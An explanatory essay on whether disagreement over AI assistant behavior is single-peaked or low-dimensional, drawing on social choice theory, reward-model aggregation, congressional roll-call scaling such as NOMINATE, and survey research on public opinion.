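# Whether disagreement over AI behavior is low-dimensional or single-peaked

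## What single-peaked and low-dimensional mean, and why it matters for AI

In social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into one decision, preferences are single-peaked if the options can be ordered along a line so that each person has one favorite and likes options less the farther they are from it in either direction. Preferences are low-dimensional if a few scales account for most of the differences between people. The economist Duncan Black described single-peakedness in 1948 in his work on committees. It matters for AI because very many people use the same few models and want different things from them. Some want an assistant that refuses any risky request, some want one that answers everything, and others want something in between. If their preferences are single-peaked, majority voting among possible behaviors has a clear winner, and a simple rule for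 choosing a behavior gives nobody a reason to lie about what they want. Neither result is guaranteed if preferences aren't single-peaked.

A preference profile is the collection of rankings that a group of people give to the same options, such as tax rates, candidates or versions of an AI assistant. An axis is a left-to-right ordering of those options, such as from least to most cautious. A ranking is single-peaked on an axis if it has one favorite and options rank lower as you move away from it in either direction. A profile is single-peaked if every ranking in it is single-peaked on the same axis. For example, it would be odd for a politician who likes an income tax rate of 20% best to rank 70% second and 40% third (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022, *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*).

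Equivalently, a ranking is single-peaked on an axis exactly when no option is ranked below both something to its left and something to its right. So only the two options at the ends of the axis can be anyone's last choice, and if three different options each come last for somebody, no axis makes all their rankings single-peaked. The condition also gets more demanding as the number of options grows. With three options, 4 of the 6 possible rankings are single-peaked on a given axis; with five, 16 of 120 are; and with ten, 512 of about 3.6 million are. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of structure with three options but strong evidence with ten.

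A person's ideal point is the position they like best on a scale, or in a space made of several scales. A dimension of disagreement is one of the independent scales needed to describe how people's preferences differ. Researchers usually estimate these scales from patterns in people's choices, and a scale estimated this way is called a latent factor. They can judge the result by its held-out accuracy, which is the share of choices it predicts correctly in data not used for fitting. Theorists often assume that people prefer whichever option is closer to their ideal point, and call such preferences Euclidean. Miller (2014) explains in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* that this is a stronger assumption than single-peakedness. For example, two people who both like medium caution best may have single-peaked rankings even if one would rather err toward strictness and the other toward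 freedom. If their preferences were Euclidean, they would agree on every comparison because they share an ideal point.

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Sometimes there is none. In a majority cycle, a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, so whichever of the three the group picks, most members would have preferred another. A rule for choosing among options is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences.

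### Why the structure matters when many people share one AI

AI developers already combine conflicting preferences, usually without deliberately choosing a voting rule. In the standard method, annotators (people who compare or rate AI responses to produce training or evaluation data) choose the better of two responses. The developer uses the resulting preference dataset to train a reward model, which scores how much people would like a response, and then trains the AI model to earn high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when annotators really disagree, fitting one reward model amounts to aggregating their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that with three or more options, any voting rule that accepts every possible ranking and makes it possible for each option to win either makes one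 person a dictator or sometimes rewards lying. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give an example with ratings from 0 to 10 in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. An evaluator thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. If she rates it honestly, the average is 5, but if she reports 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 she wanted.

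Single-peaked preferences offer a way around the theorem. The median person is the one in the middle when people are ordered by their favorites. Black showed that if all rankings are single-peaked on one axis, no option beats the median person's favorite in a majority vote. With an odd number of people, that favorite is a Condorcet winner and majority cycles cannot occur. Choosing it is also strategyproof. In the ratings example, the median is 6 whether the evaluator reports a 3 or a 0. In 1980 Hervé Moulin identified every strategyproof rule for a known axis that treats people alike and never picks an option when there is another that everybody prefers. For n people, each such rule takes the median of their n reported favorites and n − 1 positions fixed in advance. A developer can choose those positions. If they are all at the strict end, for instance, the rule selects the most cautious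 level that anybody favors, and still nobody can gain by lying.

### Three levels of caution

Suppose three users share an assistant whose developer can set its caution to Low, Medium or High. At Low it answers nearly everything, and at High it refuses anything that might be risky.

| User | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Low | Medium | High |
| Ben | Medium | High | Low |
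| Chloe | High | Medium | Low |

All these rankings are single-peaked on the axis Low–Medium–High. Medium beats Low because Ben and Chloe prefer it, and it beats High because Ana and Ben prefer it. Ben is the median user and Medium is his favorite, so it wins, as Black's result implies.

Now suppose Chloe ranks the settings High, Low, Medium. She would rather have the assistant strict or free than in between. This could be a reasonable view, since she may think that half-answers frustrate honest users and still help dishonest ones. But the majority preference now forms a cycle, because Low beats Medium (Ana and Chloe), Medium beats High (Ana and Ben), and High beats Low (Ben and Chloe), each by two votes to one.

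Reordering the options does not help. Three options allow only three axes, not counting mirror images, and these differ only in which option is in the middle. On a single-peaked axis, the middle option cannot be anyone's last choice. High is Ana's last choice, Low is Ben's and Medium is Chloe's, so every axis fails for one of them.

Chloe's change leaves all the users' favorites the same, so a survey of favorites alone would produce identical data in both cases, and the median rule would return Medium in both. But in the second case, Ana and Chloe both prefer Low to Medium. A spread of favorites along a scale therefore does not prove that a majority supports the median setting. To establish that, a survey must also ask about second and third choices.

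A reward model can hide the cycle. Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response one score and turns score differences into probabilities of being preferred. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the score each response can get, these scores rank responses by the Borda rule, a voting method that counts how often each option wins across all comparisons. With Chloe's original ranking, Medium wins 4 of its 6 comparisons (two opponents, three users), High wins 3 and Low wins 2. With her changed ranking, each setting wins 3 of 6, so all three get the same score. A developer who saw only those scores might conclude that users are indifferent, although they split two to one on every pair of settings.

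Single-peakedness alone also does not make this kind of training behave like a median rule. Suppose three of five users rank Low, Medium, High and the other two rank Medium, High, Low. The profile is single-peaked, and Low is the Condorcet winner because three of the five like it best. But Medium gets the higher Bradley–Terry score, because it wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and Low wins 6. If two of the users who favor Low falsely put Medium last, Medium drops to 5 wins and Low comes out on top, so lying gets them their favorite setting. It also misleads anyone studying the data, because every setting is now someone's reported last choice and the group's preferences no longer look single-peaked. Black's and Moulin's results help only a developer who uses a median-type rule.

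### Two dimensions can still produce a cycle

Chloe's preferences are not single-peaked on the axis because she dislikes the middle. With a second dimension, a cycle can arise even when everyone has a single ideal point and prefers whatever is closer to it. In this example, the horizontal scale measures caution and the vertical scale measures warmth of tone, each with an arbitrary zero. Three users have their ideal points at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the developer offers three versions of the assistant: x at (0.125, 0.217), y at (0.75, 0) and z at (0.625, 0.65). The table gives the distance from each user to each version.

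| User and ideal point | x | y | z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.90 | x, y, z |
| Eva (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.75 | y, z, x |
| Finn (0.5, 0.866) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.25 | z, x, y |

Dev and Finn prefer x to y, Dev and Eva prefer y to z, and Eva and Finn prefer z to x. Majority preference therefore forms a cycle, even though two dimensions describe these users perfectly.

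A better-placed fourth version is unlikely to settle the matter, as a theorem Charles Plott published in 1967 shows. As Miller states it, for an odd number of people with Euclidean preferences and no two ideal points in the same place, a point in the plane is unbeaten only if it is somebody's ideal point and the remaining people can be paired so that the members of each pair lie on a straight line through it, on opposite sides. For three people, this means that all the ideal points lie on one line, which is the one-dimensional case. The triangle does not meet this condition, and its center, (0.5, 0.289), which is 0.577 from everybody, loses to (0.5, 0), which is only 0.5 from Dev and from Eva. The same problem arises in larger groups. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, extended Plott's condition to a continuous spread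 of voters, where it requires the same kind of exact balance in every direction. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, had already found that in spaces with more than one dimension, the known conditions for avoiding cycles are incompatible with even very modest differences of taste.

McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that when there is no unbeaten point, virtually all points generally belong to a single cycle. Somebody who controls the order of the votes can then lead the group from almost any point to almost any other through a chain of majority decisions, even to a point that everybody likes less than some alternative. In the triangle, a single vote can lead to such a point. Dev and Eva would vote to move from the center to (0.5, −0.28) because it is 0.573 from each of them, slightly closer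 to them than the center, although all three users prefer (0.5, 0) to it. A company that kept replacing its model with whichever new version won a majority against the old one could in principle drift the same way.

In practice the drift is probably slower and narrower than the theorem permits. Miller explains why using the yolk, which is the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. An option can lose only to options that are at most twice the yolk's radius further from the yolk's center. When the yolk is small, an agenda that leads far out needs many steps and has to jump back and forth across the space. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller conclude that plausible agendas will probably end in the central area. The triangle is an unfavorable case because, with only three users, the yolk is the triangle's inscribed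 circle.

Another remedy is to settle each scale separately. Among Dev, Eva and Finn, the median caution is 0.5 and the median warmth is 0, which gives (0.5, 0). No proposal that changes only one of these values can beat it, but (0.3, 0.3) changes both and wins because Dev and Finn prefer it. The outcome also depends on how the developer defines the scales, since rotating the dimensions changes it. This is a real difficulty for AI because the developer has no natural list of dimensions to start from.

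### Five claims that people often run together

Somebody who remarks that opinions on AI behavior "fall on a spectrum" may have in mind any of these:

- A few dimensions describe the disagreement.
- Each person has one peak.
- Everyone shares the axis.
- Most people's peaks lie near the middle.
- A Condorcet winner exists.

A profile is single-peaked when each person has one peak and everyone shares the same axis. This guarantees a Condorcet winner if the number of people is odd. If the number is even, it guarantees an option that never loses, though it may tie. Neither condition alone gives this guarantee. Any ranking without ties is single-peaked on some axis, so everyone in both cycles above has one peak if each person may use a private axis. Sharing an axis doesn't ensure one peak each, because Chloe can agree with Ana and Ben that Medium lies between Low and High and still have two peaks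 on that axis.

If everybody's ideal point and every option lie on one line and people prefer nearer options, the profile is single-peaked and the guarantee follows. The guarantee fails in two dimensions, as the triangle shows. An estimated latent factor may also place the people on a line without placing the options on it. Elkind and colleagues call a profile single-crossing if the people can be ordered so that the preference between any two options switches at most once along the line. Take Ana (Low, Medium, High), the changed Chloe (High, Low, Medium) and a new user, Gus (High, Medium, Low), in that order. Each pair of options switches just once, but the profile is not single-peaked because each setting is somebody's last choice. It still has no cycle, because in a single-crossing profile with an odd number of people, the majority's ranking is always that of the person in the middle, here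 Chloe.

Preferences can be single-peaked even when people disagree along more than one dimension. With four caution levels, people could differ over which of the two middle levels is best and, independently, over which extreme is worst. All four combinations are single-peaked on the same axis, but no ordering of the four kinds of people is single-crossing. A low-dimensional fit can also be uninformative when there are few options. Any set of rankings of four options fits a Euclidean model in three dimensions and a two-dimensional version of single-peakedness. A finding that two dimensions suffice is therefore informative only if the study included enough options for two dimensions to fail.

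Having most people's peaks near the middle is neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority winner. If 50 users rank Low, Medium, High, another 50 rank High, Medium, Low, and one likes Medium best, opinion is highly polarized, but Medium still beats each alternative by 51 votes to 50. Shrinking the whole triangle, versions included, to a hundredth of its size would put all the ideal points very close together, but the cycle would remain because only relative distances matter. Concentrated opinion can still help when a change needs more than a simple majority. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which, in any number of dimensions, no alternative can beat the mean voter's favorite if a challenger needs a 64% majority. Under those conditions, a developer who required that much support before changing a setting could have a stable policy where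 simple majorities would keep overturning one another.

The existence of a Condorcet winner implies none of the other claims. Suppose Ana, Ben and the changed Chloe get a fourth option, an assistant that first asks users what they need, and all three like it best. That option is a Condorcet winner, but the other three still form a cycle, which matters again if the fourth is unavailable. A Condorcet winner does give some protection against lying. Elkind and colleagues prove that choosing it is strategyproof as long as one exists both before and after the false report. But a lie can create a cycle that leaves no Condorcet winner. If Chloe's true ranking is her original one (High, Medium, Low), Medium wins, but she can create a cycle by reporting (High, Low, Medium), and a tie-breaking rule might then choose High.

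Single-peakedness prevents cycles, but a profile can be free of them without it. In 1966 the economist Amartya Sen proposed a looser condition called value restriction. It requires that among any three options there is one that nobody ranks first of the three, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Single-peaked profiles satisfy it because nobody ranks the middle option last. Ana, the changed Chloe and Gus satisfy it because none of them ranks Medium first. Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik later showed that no looser limit on which rankings people may hold rules out cycles for every odd-sized group of people holding the allowed rankings. A particular group can violate even value restriction and still have no cycle if enough of its members share a ranking. For example, if two more users join the cyclic trio and share Chloe's changed ranking, three of the five hold it, so the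 majority's order is the same as hers. In real elections, ballots are hardly ever fully single-peaked, yet several studies that Elkind and colleagues cite suggest that cycles are rare.

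## Votes in the US Congress and other legislatures

The best-known evidence that one scale can summarize much political disagreement comes from legislatures. Researchers look for patterns in roll calls, which are recorded votes by each member on hundreds of questions. In the US Congress, a single scale running roughly from liberal to conservative reproduces more than 80% of individual votes. This is good evidence that voting there is low-dimensional, but almost no evidence that legislators' preferences are single-peaked, because the models used to build the scale assume single-peaked preferences.

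### How an ideal-point model works

In the 1980s the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed NOMINATE, a procedure that places legislators and votes on one scale using only the record of yeas and nays. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, proposed a Bayesian alternative with simpler mathematics. In both, each legislator has an ideal point, and each vote is a choice between two outcomes: the policy that results if the yeas win and the policy that results if the nays win. Clinton and colleagues' version gives a legislator with ideal point x these utilities for a yea outcome at y and a nay outcome at n:

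U(yea) = −(x − y)² + noise

U(nay) = −(x − n)² + noise

She votes yea if the first line is larger. The noise stands for everything the scale leaves out, such as favors and mistakes. Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2(y − n)(x − (y + n)/2), plus noise. Apart from the noise, her vote depends only on which side of the midpoint, (y + n)/2, she is on. This midpoint is called the vote's cutting point.

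Here are five legislators and three votes:

| Legislator | Ideal point | Vote 1 | Vote 2 | Vote 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | −2 | Yea | Yea | Nay |
| Ito | −1 | Nay | Yea | Yea |
| Jones | 0 | Nay | Yea | Yea |
| Khan | 1 | Nay | Nay | Yea |
| Lopez | 2 | Nay | Nay | Nay |
| *Yea outcome, nay outcome* | | −2, −1 | −1, 2 | 0, 3 |
| *Cutting point* | | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

On vote 2, Jones is 1 from the yea outcome and 2 from the nay outcome, so the model predicts a yea. If the noise in the difference has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, the probability of a yea is 84% for Jones, 16% for Khan and nearly 100% for Hall. The model predicts 14 of the 15 votes correctly. The exception is vote 3, where Hall voted nay but the model predicts a yea because Hall is much closer to the yea outcome at 0 than to the nay outcome at 3.

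Researchers see only the yeas and nays, so they must infer the positions of legislators and votes from them. Everson, Valelly and colleagues (2016), in *NOMINATE and American Political Development*, explain how NOMINATE searches for the positions that make the observed votes most probable. It holds the legislators' positions fixed while it estimates the votes' positions, then does the reverse, then adjusts the shape of the utility function, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle. Clinton and colleagues instead simulate many sets of positions compatible with the voting record, which also shows how uncertain each estimate is. They estimate a 98% probability that Susan Collins was the 50th senator from the left in 1999–2000. The scale has no natural zero, unit or direction, so researchers must set these, for example by putting Edward Kennedy at −1 and Jesse Helms at +1.

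NOMINATE uses a bell-shaped utility, β·exp(−w²d²/2) plus noise, where d is the distance to the outcome, w is the weight of the dimension and β sets how strongly policy counts relative to noise. Using this instead of squared distances matters mainly for extremists. With squared distances, Hall's advantage from voting yea on vote 3 is 21 and Jones's is only 9, so Hall should be more likely to vote yea. With the bell curve and w = 0.5, Hall's advantage is 0.56β and Jones's is 0.68β, which makes Jones the more likely of the two to vote yea, because somebody far from both outcomes cares less about which one wins. For most legislators the choice hardly matters, and in the 1999–2000 House, Clinton and colleagues' ideal points correlated with NOMINATE's at 0.996.

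### How well one dimension fits Congress

Poole and Rosenthal (1990), in *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, analyzed every roll call from 1789 to 1985 and found one predominant dimension and, at times, a less important second one. According to Everson and colleagues, one dimension classified about 83% of individual votes correctly, two classified about 85%, and further dimensions added almost nothing. Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *"Common Space" DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors*, extended the record to 2014 and correctly classified 87.2% of nearly 17 million individual choices with two dimensions.

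These percentages flatter the model. If every motion passed by 95 votes to 5, someone who knew nothing about the legislators could guess that everybody votes with the majority and be right 95% of the time. NOMINATE drops only the most lopsided votes, those with a minority below 2.5%. Carroll and colleagues therefore also report the aggregate proportional reduction in error (APRE), which they calculate over all roll calls together:

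APRE = (total minority votes − classification errors) / total minority votes

APRE is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the majority side and 1 for a model without errors. The three votes above have minorities of 1, 2 and 2, so guessing the majority side gets 10 of the 15 individual votes right and 5 wrong. The model makes one error, so its APRE is (5 − 1)/5 = 0.80.

*Using W-NOMINATE in R* (Lo 2023) reports both measures for several sets of votes, including artificial ones that Lo generated from a one-dimensional model with noise. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

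| Votes | Correct, one dimension | Correct, two dimensions | APRE, one | APRE, two | Correct if guessing the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, 1789–2014 (Carroll and colleagues) | – | 87.2% | – | 0.62 | 66.2% |
| Senate farm votes, 1967–68 (Lo) | 79.8% | 84.8% | 0.37 | 0.52 | 68.1% |
| UN General Assembly, first three sessions (Lo) | 89.4% | 92.6% | 0.57 | 0.70 | 75.4% |
| Artificial one-dimensional data (Lo) | 91.5% | – | 0.81 | – | 54.5% |

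One dimension correctly classifies a larger share of votes in the early UN than two dimensions do in Congress. But it has a lower aggregate proportional reduction in error (APRE), which measures improvement over predicting that everyone votes with the majority, because UN majorities were larger. Even in artificial data where one dimension is exactly right, ordinary noise can hold correct classification to about 90%.

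The fit has also changed over time. The *About the project* page of Voteview, which publishes the NOMINATE scores, describes the second dimension as picking up splits within the parties, over slavery and currency in some periods and civil rights in others. Everson and colleagues give the example of a Southern Democrat in the New Deal era who was liberal on one dimension, voting for liberal economic policies, and conservative on the other, voting against anti-lynching bills. The 1967–68 farm votes come from the end of the period when civil rights split the parties, and adding a second dimension raised the share classified correctly by 5 percentage points. Those votes were hand-picked from one issue, so the gain across all votes was probably smaller.

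Carroll and colleagues report that APRE has risen since the 1970s to about 0.85, which implies roughly 95% correct classification, given that majorities average 65% to 70%. They explain that most votes now set one whole party and the nearest wing of the other against everyone else. Party-line voting has grown further since. Saunders's *Watch Congress Evolve in Two and a Half Minutes* reports that a majority of one party opposed a majority of the other on 85.3% of roll calls in 2025, the highest share since the count began in 1953.

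A one-dimensional scale can fit votes better without showing more about how members of the same party differ. A strict party-line vote fits any scale that puts all the Democrats on one side and all the Republicans on the other. If every vote were like that, one dimension would classify every vote correctly, but nobody could tell a moderate Democrat from a radical one.

### Other assemblies

The first dimension is left-right in some legislatures but not all. Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland applied NOMINATE to the European Parliament's roll calls from 1979 to 2001 and found that the main dimension matched left and right in national politics, even though the members came from many countries and their parties had no single government to support or bring down. The weaker second dimension mixed attitudes to European integration with conflict between governing and opposition parties.

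Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten placed countries on a single scale based on their votes in the UN General Assembly, and interpreted it as support for the US-led liberal international order. A socialist and a conservative government can easily have similar scores. Their method treats abstention as a middle response between yes and no, whereas Lo's analysis treats it as missing data. It also relies on resolutions repeated in nearly the same words each year to separate changes in a country's position from changes in the agenda.

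A dimension can predict votes well and still be wrong about who is on the left, and the British House of Commons is the clearest example. Arthur Spirling and Iain McLean examined scores from a related method, Optimal Classification, which orders legislators to minimize errors without specifying a utility function. The orderings were misleading because left-wing Labour rebels sometimes voted with the Conservatives against a Labour government they considered too moderate, so the method placed them closer to the Conservatives than loyal Labour members were. The dimension largely separated government from opposition.

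### Are there more dimensions?

In 1997, James Heckman and James Snyder challenged Poole and Rosenthal's finding that congressional voting has few dimensions. In their model, the probability that a legislator votes yea is a linear function of the legislator's position, so they could estimate the model by factor analysis and test statistically how many dimensions it needed. They found more dimensions than Poole and Rosenthal had, and concluded that there were too many for a median-voter model to describe congressional voting.

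The extra dimensions may be real but contribute little. Adding a second dimension raises the share of votes classified correctly by about 2 percentage points, and further dimensions raise it hardly at all, although each one adds many parameters to the model. For the House of 1973–74, Clinton and colleagues count 2,276 parameters with one dimension and 3,635 with two. None of the classification rates above was measured on held-out votes, so some of the small gain could be overfitting.

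Some of the additional dimensions in a factor analysis may also be a product of its linear form. If Hall had voted yea on vote 3, one ordering of the five legislators would explain all 15 votes perfectly. A linear model would still need three dimensions to reproduce them, because votes switch abruptly from yea to nay at a cutting point, whereas a straight line changes gradually. I would not dismiss Heckman and Snyder on this ground alone, since some of their dimensions concerned specific issues, and an issue that comes up in 2% of votes can matter a great deal while barely changing an average.

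*Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer method that places legislators and bills in one space with true geometric distances. The resulting map makes issues that cut across the main divide easier to see, and the method predicts votes about as well as standard models.

A minor second dimension barely improves predictions of votes, but it matters for majority rule. Even slight differences on a second scale can upset the exact balance of positions that Plott's theorem requires for an option to survive a majority vote against every alternative. The outcomes that majorities choose then still usually stay near the center of the voters' positions.

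### When both extremes vote together

Standard models cannot represent the pattern in vote 3, where Hall, on the far left, and Lopez, on the far right, both oppose a policy that the three legislators between them support. These models separate yeas from nays with a single cutting point, which cannot divide both ends from the middle. Worse, the model could place Hall on the far right, beyond Lopez, and still classify 14 of 15 votes correctly, with the one error on vote 2 instead of vote 3.

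In Congress, members at both ends sometimes vote together against the middle. *Logit unfolding choice models for binary data* (2024) discusses a House resolution that all the Republicans and three Democrats voted against. The three included Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, who are often considered to be at their party's left end. *Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023) handles such votes with a model that psychologists first developed for surveys. The model splits "no" into a no from the left and a no from the right, estimates the probability of each, and adds them together. Support can then peak at one point and fall on both sides. With a peak near 0 for vote 3, this model would classify all 15 votes in the example correctly, with Hall still on the left. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery found that it fit the 2019–20 Congress better than standard models did, and that it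 gave nearly identical results where the extremes did not vote together.

Poole and Rosenthal tried a model with two cutting points per vote and found that it classified votes little better. Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, estimate that fewer than 1 in 500 votes in the House since the late 1880s were protest votes, in which a majority-party member opposed a bill that she preferred to the status quo. But these few votes can badly distort estimates of individual members' positions. In the 2021–22 House, a standard model ranked the six members of the left-wing "Squad" between 56th and 187th most liberal. After Fowler and Lewis allowed for protest votes, the six ranked among the seven most liberal members.

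Fowler and Lewis also checked whether protest voting was just another dimension of ideology, and found that adding dimensions to a standard model did not reproduce their scores. A two-dimensional model can still hide some of the effect of protest votes. *$\ell_0$-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) reports that correcting for these votes changed legislators' estimated positions less in two dimensions than in one, because the model could use the second dimension to fit the odd votes.

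None of this shows whether Hall prefers 0 or 3, because Hall could vote no in either case. Hall may prefer 0 to 3 and vote no to put pressure on party leaders. The vote is then insincere, and Hall's preferences can still be single-peaked. Or Hall may really prefer keeping the policy at 3 to a compromise at 0, perhaps because a compromise would end the campaign for something better. Hall would then have two peaks, like Chloe when she preferred a free assistant to a moderately cautious one.

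### Why roll calls cannot show single-peaked preferences

A yes-or-no vote cannot by itself show whether a legislator's preferences are single-peaked, even when standard models predict the vote perfectly, because any ranking of two options is single-peaked on any axis. A researcher needs the same person's ranking of at least three options to find a violation, and most roll calls compare a different pair of policies each time.

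Legislators' estimated positions cannot show whether their preferences are single-peaked. Carroll and colleagues warn that the data only poorly determine where the yea and nay outcomes lie, although they do determine the line that divides supporters from opponents. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery explain that when people with utilities like those Clinton and colleagues assume choose between two options, the peak drops out of the equation, and the probability of a yea only rises or only falls along the scale. Clinton and colleagues note that their model is equivalent to one used in educational testing, with a legislator's position corresponding to a student's ability and a yea to a correct answer. The testing model does not assume that students prefer a particular level of difficulty.

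A one-dimensional model can fit every vote even when preferences aren't single-peaked, as the users from the three-level caution example show. Suppose Ana (Low, Medium, High), the changed Chloe (High, Low, Medium) and Gus (High, Medium, Low) vote on each pair of settings. With the three in that order, a single cutting point splits them correctly in each vote, so the model gets all nine individual votes right. But no axis makes their preferences single-peaked. The model can still fit the votes because it gives each vote its own pair of outcome positions, so Medium's position can change from one vote to the next.

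Replacing Gus with Ben (Medium, High, Low) restores the majority cycle. Each vote isolates a different person, and no cutting point can separate the person in the middle of the scale from the other two. The model therefore makes one error and classifies 8 of the 9 individual votes correctly (89%), with an APRE of 0.67. Three equal blocs of any size would give the same figures. Both are higher than Carroll and colleagues' two-dimensional results for Congress from 1789 to 2014. A classification rate at that level therefore cannot rule out majority cycles in Congress, though this example gives no reason to think they occur.

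A close one-dimensional fit supports something like the single-crossing condition, which would rule out cycles if it held for every pair of available policies. But the evidence covers only the pairs that reached a vote, and party leaders strongly influence which pairs do.

Occasionally a legislature votes on enough versions of a bill to come close to testing whether its members' preferences are single-peaked. In 1956 the House adopted Adam Clayton Powell's amendment denying school-construction money to segregated schools, and then rejected the amended bill. The political scientist William Riker argued that the original bill would have beaten the status quo, which would complete a majority cycle. The House never took that vote, so his argument depends on reconstructing how members would have voted.

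## Political opinions of ordinary citizens

Ordinary citizens' opinions fit a single scale much less well than legislators' votes do. In a 2014 survey of Americans, one ideological scale accounted for about a seventh of the variation in answers about policy. About three-sevenths came from stable views specific to one issue, and the rest came from people changing their answers when asked again. Political scientists have debated since the 1960s whether people who change their answers have real opinions.

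### Converse and answers without opinions

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used "constraint" to mean how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. He compared candidates for Congress in 1958 with a national sample who answered similar questions that year. The table gives the average correlations, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one.

| Opinions compared | Candidates | Public |
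|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Candidates' opinions on domestic issues predicted their opinions on foreign policy slightly better than the public's opinions on one domestic issue predicted their opinions on another. The public also combined opinions differently. Candidates who supported federal aid to education usually also favored an active role abroad, but assuming the same of the public would have led to worse predictions than assuming no connection.

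Weak links between opinions on different issues could mean that citizens hold firm opinions in unusual combinations. Converse rejected this explanation because people's answers changed so much. When interviewers asked the same people the same question about two years apart, only about 65% took the same side both times, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. He estimated from roll-call votes that about 90% of members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

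People's answers from four years earlier predicted their latest answers as well as their answers from two years earlier did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the more recent answers should have predicted better. Converse proposed that some people had fixed opinions and the others answered as if flipping a coin. This model fit almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power, and somewhat less well for other issues. If the coin-flippers pick each side half the time, then 13 in 20 people giving the same answer twice implies that only about 30% have an opinion. Those 30% give the same answer both times, and half of the other 70% do so by chance, which adds up to 65%.

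Political scientists use the term "nonattitudes" for answers that don't reflect a real opinion. Converse found that people with an opinion on one issue often had none on another. One person might care about racial policy but know nothing about foreign aid, while a neighbor might care only about foreign aid. Among people with real opinions on both issues being compared, those opinions were much more strongly linked, closer to the level found among candidates.

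### What averaging many questions removes

The same pattern of changes could arise if people had fixed opinions but gave noisy answers, because the questions were vague or they answered in a hurry. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that this kind of measurement error explained much of the apparent instability. If V is the variance of people's true opinions and N is the variance of the noise in one answer, the correlation between two answers to the same question is V/(V + N), whether the answers are two years apart or four.

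Averaging answers to k questions on the same subject reduces the noise and raises the correlation between one interview and the next to V/(V + N/k). If V is 1 and N is 1.5, the correlation is 0.40 for a single question and 0.87 for the average of ten. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder applied this idea to American surveys in 2008. They found that when they averaged many questions on a broad subject, people's positions were far more stable than single answers had suggested and predicted their votes better.

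But averaging also removes real opinions about particular policies. Suppose someone always supports background checks for gun buyers and always opposes banning any type of gun. Her average on gun control is in the middle, which hides two firm views. So although the 2008 result shows that people have stable general leanings within a subject, it does not show how much those leanings explain their opinions about each policy.

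Later studies also disagree about how many people hold stable opinions. Freeze and Montgomery (2015) argue in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* that earlier accounts exaggerated how unstable and incoherent public opinion is. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018) found that, even after correcting for measurement error, stable policy opinions are largely confined to people who know which positions go together in party politics and who agree with their own party.

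### Ideology, issue-specific views and instability

Researchers can separate noise from firm views about single issues by asking people the same questions more than once. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, did this with a survey by the political scientist David Broockman. He asked 1,137 Americans about 13 prominent issues in January 2014, and 513 of them answered again in late February. Each question offered seven policies. The middle one was the status quo, the ones on either side of it were the typical positions of the two parties, and the others were more extreme.

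Lauderdale and colleagues modeled the opinion that person i expresses on issue j in interview t as a sum of three terms:

opinion = β_j·θ_i + ν_ij + ε_ijt

Here θ_i is the person's position on a scale shared by all the issues, and β_j is how strongly that position affects the person's opinion on issue j. ν_ij is the person's lasting departure from what the scale predicts, such as a consistent liberal's firm support for tighter immigration rules. The last term, ε_ijt, is whatever changes between interviews. Each term's share is its variance divided by the total variance. In the last three rows of the table, the issue-specific share is what remains after subtracting the other two shares.

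| Model or group | Ideology | Issue-specific views | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, one dimension | 14% | 42% | 45% |
| Everyone, two dimensions | 24% | 31% | 45% |
| High political knowledge, one dimension | 23% | 39% | 38% |
| Low political knowledge, one dimension | 12% | 37% | 51% |

These results support Converse's claim that ideology is weak, but not his explanation for it. He took unstable answers as evidence that people did not hold firm but unusual combinations of opinions, yet about three-quarters of the stable variation was unrelated to the shared scale. For example, opinions on immigration and marijuana were among the most stable, but other opinions barely predicted them. Medicare, taxes, social security and health care were the most ideological issues. Opinions on unions were both unstable and weakly related to the scale.

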